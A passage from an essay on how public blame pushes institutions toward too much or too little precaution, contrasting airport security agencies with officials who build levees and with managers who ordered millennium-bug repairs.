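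An agency that guards airports is in a different position, because after an attack the public will ask why the agency didn't stop it, and no relief programme will make up for the failure. Each passenger loses only a few minutes in a queue. Mueller and Stewart (2014) argue in *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy* that officials should treat terrorism much like other hazards and not let emotion overwhelm sensible analysis. That is good advice, but an official who follows it may be punished for one attack and will get little thanks for the money saved.

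The same public can therefore push one institution towards too much precaution and another towards too little, even though nobody sees what the precaution prevented in either case. The direction depends on whether people blame officials for the harm itself or mainly judge their response to it, and on whether anyone notices the cost of the precaution. Tabarrok's unthanked prophet is a good description of the official who builds levees, but a poor one of the manager who ordered repairs for the millennium bug, because that manager was safe from blame whether or not the repairs were needed.
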